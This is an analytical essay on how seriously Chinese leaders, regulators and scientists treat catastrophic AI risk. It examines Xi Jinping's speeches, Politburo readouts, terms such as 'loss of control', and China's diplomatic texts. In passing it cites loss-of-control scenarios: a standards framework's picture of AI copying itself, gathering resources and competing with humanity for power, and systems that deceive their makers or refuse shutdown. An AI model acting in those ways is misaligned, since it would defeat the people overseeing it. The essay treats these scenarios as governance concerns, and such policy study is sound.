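# Do Chinese officials and scientists take catastrophic AI risk seriously? Their statements, and how far these predict practice

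## Why Chinese statements on AI risk matter, and how to read them

China and the United States are the two main builders of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Scientists and officials in both countries have warned of catastrophic AI risk, the risk that AI contributes to harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of a society. Such harm could come from misuse, an accident, or loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. In China, a few prominent computer scientists began discussing these risks publicly around 2020. Regulators and diplomats followed, and in July 2026 Xi Jinping, who heads both the Communist Party and the state, spoke at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai about preventing loss of control. Foreign observers disagree about what the speakers mean and how well their statements predict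 what the Chinese state and Chinese companies will do.

Much of the interest in Chinese statements comes from an argument about who should lead in AI. Some people who want the United States and its allies to stay ahead say powerful AI would be safer there, because Chinese developers, or thieves of a Western model, would handle it less carefully. Kwan Yee Ng, a Chinese AI safety specialist, recalled in Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* that after ChatGPT's release, influential voices described a zero-sum contest and held that China did not care about the risks or would not act on them. *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (CNAS, 2023), by Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, draws a comparison with Chernobyl, where a flawed reactor, operators' mistakes and an authoritarian government's bungling caused the worst nuclear accident of the Cold War while attention was on missiles.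 It adds that Beijing's haste has invited disaster before. In *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Joe concluded that limits on the chips China can buy may lower the chance of an AI disaster.

Chinese statements of concern, which critics of this argument cite, answer only part of it. A government can worry sincerely and still hurry, hide accidents or lack the skill to prevent them, and Drexel and Kelley's case rests more on these problems than on indifference. Concern bears more directly on whether Beijing would accept limits that also bound its rivals. That question became practical in September 2026, when Xi's visit to Washington ended with an agreement on a regular dialogue about advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Neither government agreed to slow down.

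The fullest short collection of the statements is *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a July 2026 memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. The memo gathers Xi's speech, a vice premier's warning against reckless competition, an ambassador's call for a "stop button" and a Chinese scientist's remarks on extinction, and presents them as proof of a desire to coordinate. Other analysts doubt that these officials are thinking of AI escaping human control. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's July speech that it was still unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Alex Colville, in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), argued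 that "AI safety" in Chinese policy puts the Party's political security first.

Officials may also hold a position between these two, in that they may well mean runaway AI but believe that the state can deal with it. Lily Kuo, in The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), suggests that Beijing would probably respond to a rogue system by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and arresting whoever is responsible. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* similarly describes policymakers who take the possibility seriously enough to plan for it but regard AI as "powerful but governable". An official who thinks this way will write rules and drill emergency teams but has little reason to ask anyone to stop developing AI.

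### Three words with several meanings

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both "safety" and "security". *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan 2024) explains that in AI policy it can refer to extreme risks from advanced systems, the cybersecurity of models, or keeping politically sensitive content off the internet. A translator who chooses one English word is therefore interpreting which of these the speaker meant.

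Chinese leaders have applied the phrase 安全、可靠、可控 to AI since at least 2018. DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy, rendered it that year as "secure, reliable, and controllable". When Xi repeated it in 2025, two contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* on his remarks wrote "safe, reliable, and controllable", and the editor noted that no translation is quite right. "Secure" suggests protecting a state's networks from foreigners, while "safe" suggests preventing the AI itself from misbehaving. Sheehan interprets the older uses as showing that leaders had national security and sovereign control in mind.

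"Controllable" (可控, *kekong*) is at least as ambiguous. Arcesati lists political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology among its meanings. In 2014 regulators wrote "secure and controllable" into rules for banks' computer systems. The China Project's *China and the Eight Guardian Warriors of American tech* (2017) lists the requirements: Chinese-owned intellectual property for certain products, a controllable supply chain, government-certified encryption, and research and service centres inside China. None of these concerned machines escaping human control. The official account of Xi's 2025 remarks uses the word in two senses, once in the phrase above and once in 自主可控, "independent and controllable", a call for AI chips and software that do not depend on other countries.

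"Loss of control" (失控, *shikong*) is usually a more precise term, but a legal scholar writing in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established Chinese definition for the AI context. He proposed that it mean either that a system fails to operate according to the goals people intended or that people cannot effectively oversee and intervene in its operation. The glossary also shows how far usage departs from this definition. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a 2025 document from the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260), contains a scenario in which AI copies itself, gathers resources and competes with humanity for power. The same framework warns of "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, meaning that terrorists could learn how to build them. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) commentary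 reasonably treats both passages as evidence of concern about catastrophe, but only the first describes AI escaping human control. A May 2026 policy on AI agents uses "operational loss of control" in a still more modest sense. According to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, the policy requires developers to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by software that acts on a user's behalf.

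### Who speaks, and what it commits the state to

Chinese statements on AI come from speakers of very unequal authority, and a quotation without its rank is hard to use.

| Who speaks | Usual form | What it can commit the state to |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping and the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so senior leaders | Speeches; official summaries of meetings | A direction for the whole bureaucracy, seldom a specific measure |
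| The Party's Central Committee, alone or jointly with the State Council (the cabinet) | Decisions, plans, opinions | A task that some part of the state has to carry out |
| Ministries and regulators, above all the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Administrative measures; guidelines and ethical norms | Measures bind companies; guidelines and norms do not |
| Standards committees such as TC260 | Frameworks and technical standards | Little by themselves; a standard bites when a regulator demands compliance |
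| State think-tanks | Reports and test results | Nothing, though officials may draw on them |
| Individual scientists | Papers, talks, open letters | Nothing |

The same statement can carry more weight when more senior officials adopt it. Sheehan gives the example of a call to keep AI "always under human control", which an expert committee of the science ministry included in its 2021 ethical norms. He judged that soft law from one ministry did not necessarily represent the leadership. Two years later Xi introduced a diplomatic initiative with almost the same wording, which made it a principle of the top leadership, though neither text imposed requirements on companies.

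Statements from higher-ranking Chinese bodies are more certain to lead to action but less specific about what it will be. In July 2024 the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, called for a system of AI safety oversight. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, officials were certain to implement this, but the steps were unclear. Lower-level bodies give more detail. The CAC, the main regulator of online services, exerts much of its influence through the standards committee TC260, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. A company must file its model with the CAC and meet the regulator's standards before launch, so a technical standard can constrain a developer more than a speech does.

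Think-tank reports and scientists' papers are not commitments, but they sometimes reveal priorities that leaders leave unstated. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think-tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of human-level AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the event unlikely soon. Chinese officials also listen to scientists more than officials elsewhere usually do. Sheehan notes that academics fill the government's advisory bodies, while in the United States company executives dominate the debate. Gao Wen, who lectured to the Politburo on AI in 2018, co-wrote a paper in 2021 on the catastrophic potential of self-improving AI. Several of his peers have since signed joint warnings with foreign colleagues.

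The Politburo meets in private. After its study sessions, where an expert lectures and Xi then speaks, the state news agency Xinhua publishes an official summary, called a readout, but no transcript. Arcesati points out that until the Shanghai speech, Xi's most detailed remarks on AI had reached the public only in this form. Readers therefore look at how much space a readout gives each topic and what it leaves out. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of the research group Concordia AI noted that the readout of the 2025 session gave safety a whole paragraph, where such texts usually give it a sentence or two, and newly described the risks as "unprecedented". They also pointed out that it named no technology or scenario. Helen Toner of Georgetown University found it notable that the readout didn't mention large language models, agents or human-level AI, and that the lecturer was a researcher from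 an older branch of the field. Outsiders don't know what Xi said about runaway AI in the session, or whether he discussed it at all.

### Meaning, audience and cost

Three tests help in weighing any one statement.

Chinese statements on AI safety can refer to loss of control or to something else described in the same words, such as censorship. The surrounding text usually shows which. In the Third Plenum document, the AI clause stands beside food and drug safety, biosecurity and disaster relief, while a separate section deals with AI-generated content, so Sheehan could rule out censorship as its subject. Colville's evidence on a safety pledge that 17 companies signed in December 2024 suggests that the pledge was about censorship. The CAC's standards of March 2025 require developers to test models against at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values"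 first on the list. Ten of the 17 companies helped draft those standards, and Colville infers that "safety" probably meant the same thing in the pledge. That is too quick, since companies can answer to a censor and also worry about dangerous capabilities, but anyone who reads the pledge as a promise about catastrophe needs evidence for that reading.

The Chinese government has a record of telling foreigners and its own citizens different things, so the audience for a statement matters. *China as a "Cyber Great Power"* (Doshi, de La Bruyère and colleagues, 2021), a Brookings report, found that on telecommunications the government spoke to foreign audiences about free markets, openness and interdependence, while Xi said at home that "market exchange cannot bring us core technologies". A warning about AI in a UN speech is therefore weaker evidence of concern than the same warning in a Party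 journal or a domestic rule. Similar doubt applies to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) study of its origins concluded that the government backs it mainly out of a wish to take part in global discussions. Scientists' statements are less open to this doubt. Most of the remarks in Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* come from Chinese-language talks to Chinese listeners, with no English publicity, which makes a show for foreigners implausible. The essay allows that scientists may have other motives, such as wanting to join a global class of farsighted experts, and that a prominent figure may be repeating an instruction. Scientists are freest to say what they think on questions where the leadership has not yet settled its view.

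The hardest test for a statement or act to pass is whether it is a costly signal, one that someone who did not mean it would be unlikely to make. Students of international politics distinguish such signals from cheap talk, which a speaker can produce whether or not he means it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a government fears loss of control. A fearful government would sign a harmless declaration 95% of the time, and an indifferent one, which also wants to be included in negotiations, would sign 85% of the time. A signature would therefore raise the observer's estimate from 50% to about 53%. If a fearful government would hold back a flagship model 40% of the time and an indifferent one 5%, holding the model back would raise the estimate from 50% to about 89%.

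Researchers at CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown, list four ways in which a signal about AI can cost something:

- A government or company can tie its hands with a public commitment that would embarrass it if broken.
- It can sink money at the outset, for instance into testing facilities or a licensing system.
- It can accept a cost that falls due later, such as continued verification or accounting for the chips in its data centres.
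- It can pay up front for something that may repay the expense over time, such as models whose workings people can inspect.

Most Chinese statements are at best public commitments, and often weak ones. The Bletchley Declaration, which China signed at Britain's AI summit in 2023, placed no new requirements on its signatories, and Sheehan notes that Beijing had a separate motive for signing, the fear of being excluded from global rule-making. At home, a standing Party slogan describes failing to develop as the greatest threat to security. An official who asks for AI to be safe as well as advanced risks nothing under that slogan, whereas one who asks for slower development contradicts it. A statement that commits or risks little may still be sincere, because even an honest government must make sacrifices to send a signal strong enough to convince an adversary.

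### What a list of quotations can prove

A compilation such as MIRI's is enough to refute the claim that nobody in China talks about AI risk. But its compilers were looking for promising statements. No one seems to have collected the speeches on AI in which the same leaders don't mention the danger, so a reader cannot tell whether the quotations are typical. The little evidence on this suggests that they were exceptional until recently. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, wrote in the DigiChina forum on the Shanghai speech that safety used to come at the bottom of leaders' commentaries or get a perfunctory mention in a catch-all sentence.

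MIRI's October 2026 update also omits at least two unfavourable statements. In September, after the heads of several American AI companies called for a slower pace, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun complained of "fearmongering", and the state newspaper China Daily called the proposal a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. Both remarks are compatible with real concern, since a government can fear runaway AI and also distrust the Americans who warn of it. But readers need to see them to understand how Beijing responds to an actual proposal for restraint.

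The list in MIRI's memo has also grown. The April 2026 edition predates Xi's speech, the July edition opens with it, and the October edition adds a passage on self-improving AI from TC260's newest framework. This growth could reflect rising concern, or simply more official talk about AI in general. In July, MIRI introduced Xi's words with the claim that he had warned AI "could escape human control". The October edition drops that claim and keeps only the quotation, in which he speaks of measures to "forestall loss of control".

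## What Xi Jinping and other top leaders have said

China's top leaders have said little in public about the dangers of AI, mostly a sentence or a paragraph in speeches about growth and technology. But Xi's wording has changed. In 2018 he spoke of "potential risks", and in 2025 he called the risks "unprecedented". In 2026 he used the word 失控 (loss of control), first about new technologies in general and then, in Shanghai, about AI.

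### From "potential" to "unprecedented" risks

The Politburo held its first study session on AI on 31 October 2018. Xinhua's summary, available in English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), is almost entirely about development. Xi said AI has a "lead goose" effect, pulling other industries along behind it, and that faster development would help China gain the initiative in global technological competition. He wanted the core technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". Risk comes up once, in the final paragraph, after the uses of AI in schools, hospitals, elder care and policing. Xi asked for "analysis and prevention of potential risks" to protect the people's interests and national security and to keep AI "secure, reliable, and controllable". Xinhua did not report which risks he meant.

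These summaries are worth reading closely because the Party prepares the sessions carefully. In 2025, an anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, wrote that Party staff choose an expert and work with him on the lecture, sometimes for three months and through as many as three dress rehearsals. By the time the Politburo meets, the leader has usually formed his view, and the session serves to spread it. Only some sessions are followed by action. The industry ministry quoted a 2019 session on blockchain in guidance issued two years later, and a July 2023 session on military governance came a few months before a purge of generals.

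In July 2024, the Third Plenum called on officials to "institute oversight systems to ensure AI safety" (Wagner and Zhou's translation for DigiChina). This clause has more formal weight than anything Xi said in a study session, but it doesn't describe the danger. By spring 2025, a ChinaTalk contributor could identify few results beyond the founding of CnAISDA, which the contributor considered a place for talk rather than action.

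On 21 January 2025, six months after the plenum, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, answered a question about AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to the official account, the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), he said the world would face a "gray rhino", meaning a large and obvious danger that people ignore, if countries "descend into a disorderly competition". His warning was about a race between states, and the account doesn't mention machines escaping control. But he recommended the UN's work on nuclear safety and biosecurity as a model, which suggests that he classed AI with technologies capable of very great harm.

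Ding also compared AI to a car on an expressway, whose driver dares not press the gas pedal until he is sure the brake works. In this comparison, the brake allows the car to go fast. Ding added that China was confident of managing AI well and would not "engage in excessive international competition".

Three months later, on 25 April 2025, Xi told the Politburo's second study session on AI what China had to do to "win superiority in the field of AI". He began with basic research, high-end chips and foundational software. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) put self-reliance and practical applications in the headline. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, writing for DigiChina, read the passage on chips as a direct response to American export controls. Ding's words to foreigners and Xi's to his own officials differ much as China's earlier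 statements on telecommunications did, although Ding's qualifier "excessive" makes the two compatible.

Xinhua summarized Xi's remarks in six paragraphs, the fifth of which is about risk. He said AI brings an "unprecedented opportunity for development" and also "unprecedented risks and challenges". He told officials to speed up laws, policies and ethical rules, and to build systems for "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response". That last phrase has since become the leadership's standard wording. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called the passage Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns up to then.

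The formula's origin bears on its meaning. ChinaTalk's contributor thought the formula echoed papers that CnAISDA had distributed at the Paris AI summit that February. One of the association's stated priorities was to set "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor, could plausibly have conveyed the idea to the leadership. He signed a joint statement at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings of Chinese and foreign scientists, and had lectured at Politburo study sessions three times, most recently on emergency management in 2019.

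Wagner and Zhou pointed to similar but more ordinary phrases in ethics guidelines from 2021 and in the February 2025 revision of the National Emergency Response Plan. They thought it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the session had dealt with the most extreme risks. The phrase shows that Xi expected AI to cause emergencies for which the state should prepare, but not that he had a rogue system in mind.

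Two analysts disagreed about another phrase in the same readout. Singer traced Xi's description of AI as a "global public good" to the statement that IDAIS scientists issued in Venice in 2024, and took this as evidence that international safety ideas were reaching the leadership. ChinaTalk's contributor objected that the scientists had called AI *safety* a public good, since every country benefits when any country provides it. Xi was describing AI itself, in a paragraph about helping poorer countries build up their technology, and the Chinese adjective he used was "international" (国际), not "global" (全球). The readout supports the objection, so if Xi did borrow the phrase, he used it for another purpose.

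The same contributor was encouraged by the Party's choice of lecturers, who included Gao Wen, with his 2021 paper, and Zheng Nanning, who spoke in 2025 and has called AI a double-edged sword. The contributor concluded that Xi's experts looked more like the field's worriers than its optimists. That stretches the evidence, because Zheng has also listed giving machines "self-awareness" and emotions among the great challenges that researchers should meet. Gao has since told a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first and that fear alone is no reason to hold AI back, according to SIA's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, a Russian report that relays the South China Morning Post. He firmly opposes slowing down, but he has a specific worry about loss of control and would restrict only systems that might go beyond their design or change their own goals.

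Premier Li Qiang came closer than Xi to naming the risks when he opened WAIC on 26 July 2025, three months after Xi had spoken of unprecedented risks. He gave his foreign audience the examples of "machine hallucinations, deep fakes and AI proliferation", according to *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (Shanghai government, 2025). The first two are everyday failures and abuses of existing systems that most chatbot users would recognise, and the third is vague. *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation* (Sobhan, 2025) reported that Li also said the world urgently needed a balance between development and security, and warned that AI might become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

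### What the January 2026 readout left out

On 30 January 2026 the Politburo held a study session on "future industries", which include quantum computing, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and AI-equipped robots. The lecturer was Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think-tank. Xinhua published a summary the next day, and the American think-tank CSIS has published it in Chinese and English as *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026). Only one clause of the summary is about danger, in which Xi asks officials to "guard against related risks".

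Four months later *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, published the speech as *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* ("Forward-looking planning and development of future industries"; Xi, 2026). CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's foreign-language service, had announced that it would appear on 1 June. The *Qiushi* text gives a fuller version of the sentence that Xinhua had shortened. In it Xi repeats the 2025 call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and wants officials to deal in advance with "new types of risk" such as technology going out of control (技术失控), breaches of ethics and the misuse of data.

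Xinhua's editors had thus reduced the most specific words on risk to two vague ones. The 2018 and 2025 summaries don't mention runaway AI, but this is therefore only weak evidence that nobody raised it. Nor does the omission justify assuming that Xi said what one hopes he said. The *Qiushi* text may also differ from his original remarks, since the editors could have revised it between January and June.

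Xi gave the January speech to the Politburo behind closed doors, and the Party then published his words in Chinese for its own officials. A wish to please foreigners would not explain why he talked there about technology going out of control (技术失控). In this speech, though, the phrase covers fusion and brain implants as well as AI, and it comes in the last of five points, after a call for "extraordinary measures" to break foreign "chokeholds" on key technologies.

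Xi raised the subject again on 8 July 2026, telling a national gathering of scientists that frontier technologies such as AI were spreading faster and that their "double-edged sword" effect was "increasingly evident". *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology forever remain a tool of humans"; Wen, 2026), a *Qiushi* commentary published under a pen name, quotes the remark along with Xi's demand that officials track new technologies closely and keep them safe and controllable.

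### The Shanghai keynote

Nine days later Xi gave the keynote at WAIC, his first in person. The presidents and prime ministers of several Asian countries and the UN secretary-general attended, and the state published the full text in Chinese and English. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) made four proposals to other countries, on open innovation, risk, the diversity of civilisations and global governance, in that order.

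Xi began the passage on risk by saying that AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity". He then asked countries to take seriously its "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). In official usage, inherent risks arise inside an AI system, for example from a flaw in the model, and secondary risks arise in society when people use the system. He repeated the formula about monitoring, warning and emergency response, which he said was meant to prevent abuse and malicious use and to keep AI "always under human control", a phrase familiar from his 2023 diplomatic initiative.

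In the next sentence, Xi opposes "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" and placing one country's security above that of others. He is obviously referring to the United States, which defends its limits on chip sales to China as a matter of national security. A government that feared a dangerous model might want to keep it out of other people's hands, but Xi treats restrictions of that kind chiefly as an injustice. In his first proposal he had encouraged open source, which in AI usually means releasing models that anyone can download and no one can recall. Nothing in the speech suggests that he saw a conflict between open source and permanent human control.

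"Loss of control" comes only near the end. In the official English, with AI "advancing at a staggering speed", governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The Chinese sentence is tighter, and a rough literal translation is that the faster AI technology advances, the more firmly its direction must be set toward the good of humanity, the more exactly the degree of regulation must be judged, and the more promptly measures against loss of control must be improved. In this sentence the danger grows with the technology, which is close to what worried scientists believe. Xi's remedy is to improve safeguards in step with the technology, and he did not suggest that the technology should wait. Judging the degree of regulation "exactly" (精准) also means avoiding too much of it.

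The phrase 防范失控, "forestall loss of control", has no object, and Xi did not specify whether a single system, its users or the whole development of AI might get out of hand. Read together with "always under human control", which plainly refers to controlling AI, it most naturally means people losing control of AI. It is unclear from the phrase how they might lose it.

The English text of the speech sounds more cautious than the Chinese in two places, so quoting only the English slightly overstates the speech's caution. In the English, China lays "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", while in the Chinese it gives equal weight to development and 安全 (safety and security). The English also calls on countries to "put in place" warning systems, where the Chinese wording is to promote building them.

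The government did not emphasise loss of control to foreigners either. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' English summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), covers the whole speech and keeps "always under human control" and the line about national security, but leaves out the sentence on forestalling loss of control. This is some evidence against the idea that Xi used the phrase mainly to impress an international audience. It also suggests that the ministry's editors did not consider it the main news. The speech's new promises, none of which concerns the control of advanced AI, were 5,000 training places for people from developing countries, AI application centres with six regional organisations, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries.

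The two study sessions on AI and the keynote compare as follows.

| | October 2018 | April 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of text | Xinhua summary of a closed session | Xinhua summary of a closed session | Full text of a public speech |
| Name for the risks | "potential risks" | "unprecedented risks and challenges" | "inherent and secondary risks" |
| Goal | 安全、可靠、可控 (safe or secure, reliable, controllable) | The same phrase | The same phrase, plus "always under human control" and "forestall loss of control" |
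| Means | Risk analysis, laws, ethical principles | Adds monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Repeats the 2025 means |
| Place of risk | Within the last paragraph, on people's livelihoods | Fifth paragraph of six, after chips, industry and policy support | Second proposal of four, after innovation; again in the closing |
| Self-reliance | Core technologies "in our own hands" | "Autonomously controllable" hardware and software | Absent; open source and cooperation instead |

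Since 2018, Xi's wording has put more emphasis on control of AI and on mechanisms for maintaining it, though all three texts put development first. The word "unprecedented", which used to describe the risks, describes the pace of innovation in the keynote. In 2018, national security was something for China to protect while developing AI, but the 2026 speech mentions it only as a concept that others abuse. The 2026 speech also leaves out self-reliance. That omission is the least reliable sign of a change in his thinking, because his January speech to the Politburo mentions self-reliance repeatedly. The occasion may also explain some of the prominence of risk in Shanghai, since the conference doubled as a high-level meeting on AI governance.

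### How specialists read the keynote

Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, expects Xi's speech to lead to tighter regulation. In DigiChina's forum on the speech, she noted that he had called for new laws, risk monitoring and emergency response, and she predicted more pre-release testing of models' capabilities and stricter limits on what Chinese companies may publish. She was struck that he recommitted China to open source when many observers thought Chinese companies would soon have to give it up. Training the largest models costs so much that companies need the revenue from keeping them closed, and stronger models are more dangerous to release. She thinks Beijing accepts the danger for now because free models could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

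The speech supports her on open source, where Xi was explicit. On regulation, she infers more than he said. He asked for laws and warning systems in one of four proposals to "all countries". He said only that the government was "continuously improving" China's own rules, whereas in April 2025 he had told officials to speed up. Her forecast may still prove right, since officials respond to what their leader emphasises. Reuters' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* reported that the Party and cabinet repeated the 2025 wording in guidelines of 9 October 2026, but they did so in a plan devoted to expanding high-tech industry.

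Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group saw "a subtle but meaningful posture shift". She argued that while Chinese models lagged behind, officials considered the safety of the underlying models a distant problem and were content to regulate applications. Now that the models are near the frontier, she said, China wants to lead internationally and has to engage with others' fears to be credible. She mentioned the more than 200 researchers and former heads of state who signed a 2025 call for AI "red lines", and the foreign markets where such people have influence. She left open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic".

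In the January text, Xi warned a closed meeting about technology going out of control, nearly six months before he said anything similar to foreigners. The Foreign Ministry then left the phrase out of its summary for them. These facts cannot settle his motives, but they suggest the warning was not a performance for outsiders. They are also compatible with Lu's broader point that leaders pay more attention to a danger once their own companies could cause it. The new emphasis on risk is uneven, however. When Xi opened the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, the remarks on AI quoted in AFP's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI* were about partnership and growth. It is less clear what he told Donald Trump there, although VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* includes an American official's account of an unwritten understanding that humans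 must take part in military decisions.

Rebecca Arcesati called the speech Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, and thought his reference to "inherent" risks might mean he worries about flaws in the design of models. She doubted that he meant alignment, partly because an essay in the Party's top theory journal, published just before the speech, seemed to her to suggest a wider idea of human control than the one foreign safety researchers use. She also wrote that talk in Beijing of restricting exports of open models might come from fear of losing know-how to foreigners rather than from concern about alignment. For her, the test will be whether technical safety research accelerates after the speech or the state simply tightens its hold on the industry.

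She was apparently referring to Wen's essay. Wen asks whether people will give up their own judgement and submit to algorithms' output, whether labour will shrink to labelling data, and what will become of citizens when AI allocates information, resources and opportunities by a logic they can neither understand nor challenge. The essay includes no scenario in which an AI system resists its operators. Wen draws on the *Book of Changes* and on Marx, who held that machines extend human powers and must not come to dominate people. Wen's proposed remedies are laws, ethics reviews, accountable companies and a better-educated public.

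Arcesati's reading has the most support in the text of the three. Xi is worried that people could lose control of AI, and he has said so to the Politburo and to the world. But nothing he has published describes a system that deceives its makers, copies itself or refuses to be shut down, and his picture of a "trusted tool" fits Wen's essay at least as well as it fits a paper on alignment. Li Qiang's speech at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2026 also fits Arcesati's reading. According to The Standard's *Premier Li urges 'people-centric' AI at Wuzhen summit amid tech breakthroughs* (2026), the premier urged other countries to keep humans in control of intelligent machines, and the danger he then described was that people would become "mere appendages of technology".

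## What China has said and signed in international diplomacy

Chinese diplomats were talking about human control of AI by mid-2023, three years before Xi spoke in Shanghai of forestalling loss of control. Their main text is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a Beijing gathering of countries in China's overseas infrastructure and trade programme. That day, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said AI brings "hard-to-predict risks and challenges" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023).

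### The Global AI Governance Initiative

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), issued by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, consists of a short preamble and eleven recommendations. It says that AI governance "bears on the future of humanity" and that AI brings "unpredictable risks", but it describes no specific scenario. The dangers it names include misuse by terrorists and organised criminals, disinformation, theft of personal data and discrimination. It asks "major countries" in particular to be prudent about military AI.

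Under the fifth recommendation, countries should set up a system for testing AI according to its level of risk, and manage it in tiers. "R&D entities", the companies and laboratories that build AI, should make it easier to explain and predict, and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Taken literally, "always" would forbid developers from building a system they could not be sure of controlling, but nothing else in the text supports so strict a reading. The text sets no level of risk at which work should stop, and does not specify how a developer would show that it had control, or to whom.

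They were more specific about sovereignty. Anyone who supplies AI to another country should "strictly abide by" its laws, and nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's "social systems and social order". A foreign chatbot that criticised one-party rule to Chinese users could violate this clause.

The recommendation on equality is aimed at Washington, which had tightened its limits on chip sales to China the day before the launch. It calls for all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, to have "equal rights to develop and use AI", and for the public to have access to AI technology on open-source terms. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI and "unilateral coercive measures", Beijing's usual term for sanctions and export controls. These clauses would complicate any attempt to contain the most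 dangerous systems. An AI treaty modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest, would contradict the principle of equal rights.

In the last recommendation, China supports "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI", which is slightly weaker than supporting the institution itself. Another recommendation calls for decisions by consensus, a gradual approach and full respect for differences between countries' policies. A body that decided by consensus could not overrule China or any other country.

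The Initiative does not bind China to anything. It has no signatories, deadlines, reporting requirements or inspections, and its text relies on verbs such as "should", "support" and "oppose". China's UN ambassador sent it to the secretary-general for reference, so other states did not have to vote on it (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023).

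The Initiative may have had some effect within China. At a TC260 meeting in early November 2023, the CAC official Gao Lin proposed four ways to put it into practice, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Three amounted to discussing and promoting it. The fourth was to use it as a guiding framework for standards, and ten months later TC260 published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework.

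### The stop button

Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, went further than the Initiative three months before it appeared. On 18 July 2023, at the Security Council's first meeting on AI, chaired by Britain, he said that the effects of AI "may exceed human cognitive boundaries" and that the world must keep the technology from becoming a "runaway wild horse". He said people must have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments", and countries must ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur". He also said that "leading technology enterprises" should avoid developing or using risky technologies that may have serious negative consequences, a point that is not put as plainly in any later Chinese diplomatic text. The English text is in AGORA's *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023).

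This is a call for restraint in development as well as use, and the Initiative contains nothing as strong. But Zhang was mainly asking others to show restraint. The leading enterprises in July 2023 were American, so a company that followed his advice would probably have been a competitor of China's. He also complained that "a certain developed country" was building "exclusive small clubs" in pursuit of technological hegemony. The United States warned at the meeting against AI that censors or represses people, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *China says AI should not become a 'runaway horse'*.

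Xi's formula about monitoring, early warning and emergency response could have come from the government's own diplomatic language. ChinaTalk's contributor traced it to CnAISDA's papers of February 2025, but Zhang had already called for "effective risk warning and response mechanisms" in the 2023 speech. If so, the formula is weaker evidence that safety researchers had influenced the Politburo.

### Two texts China agreed with other governments

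Two weeks after Xi launched the Initiative, China signed the Bletchley Declaration with the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The causes they listed included deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control when a system is not aligned with human intent. China's own diplomatic texts do not use such language. Britain, as host, led the drafting, so the signature shows only that Beijing, which feared being left out, was willing to accept the wording.

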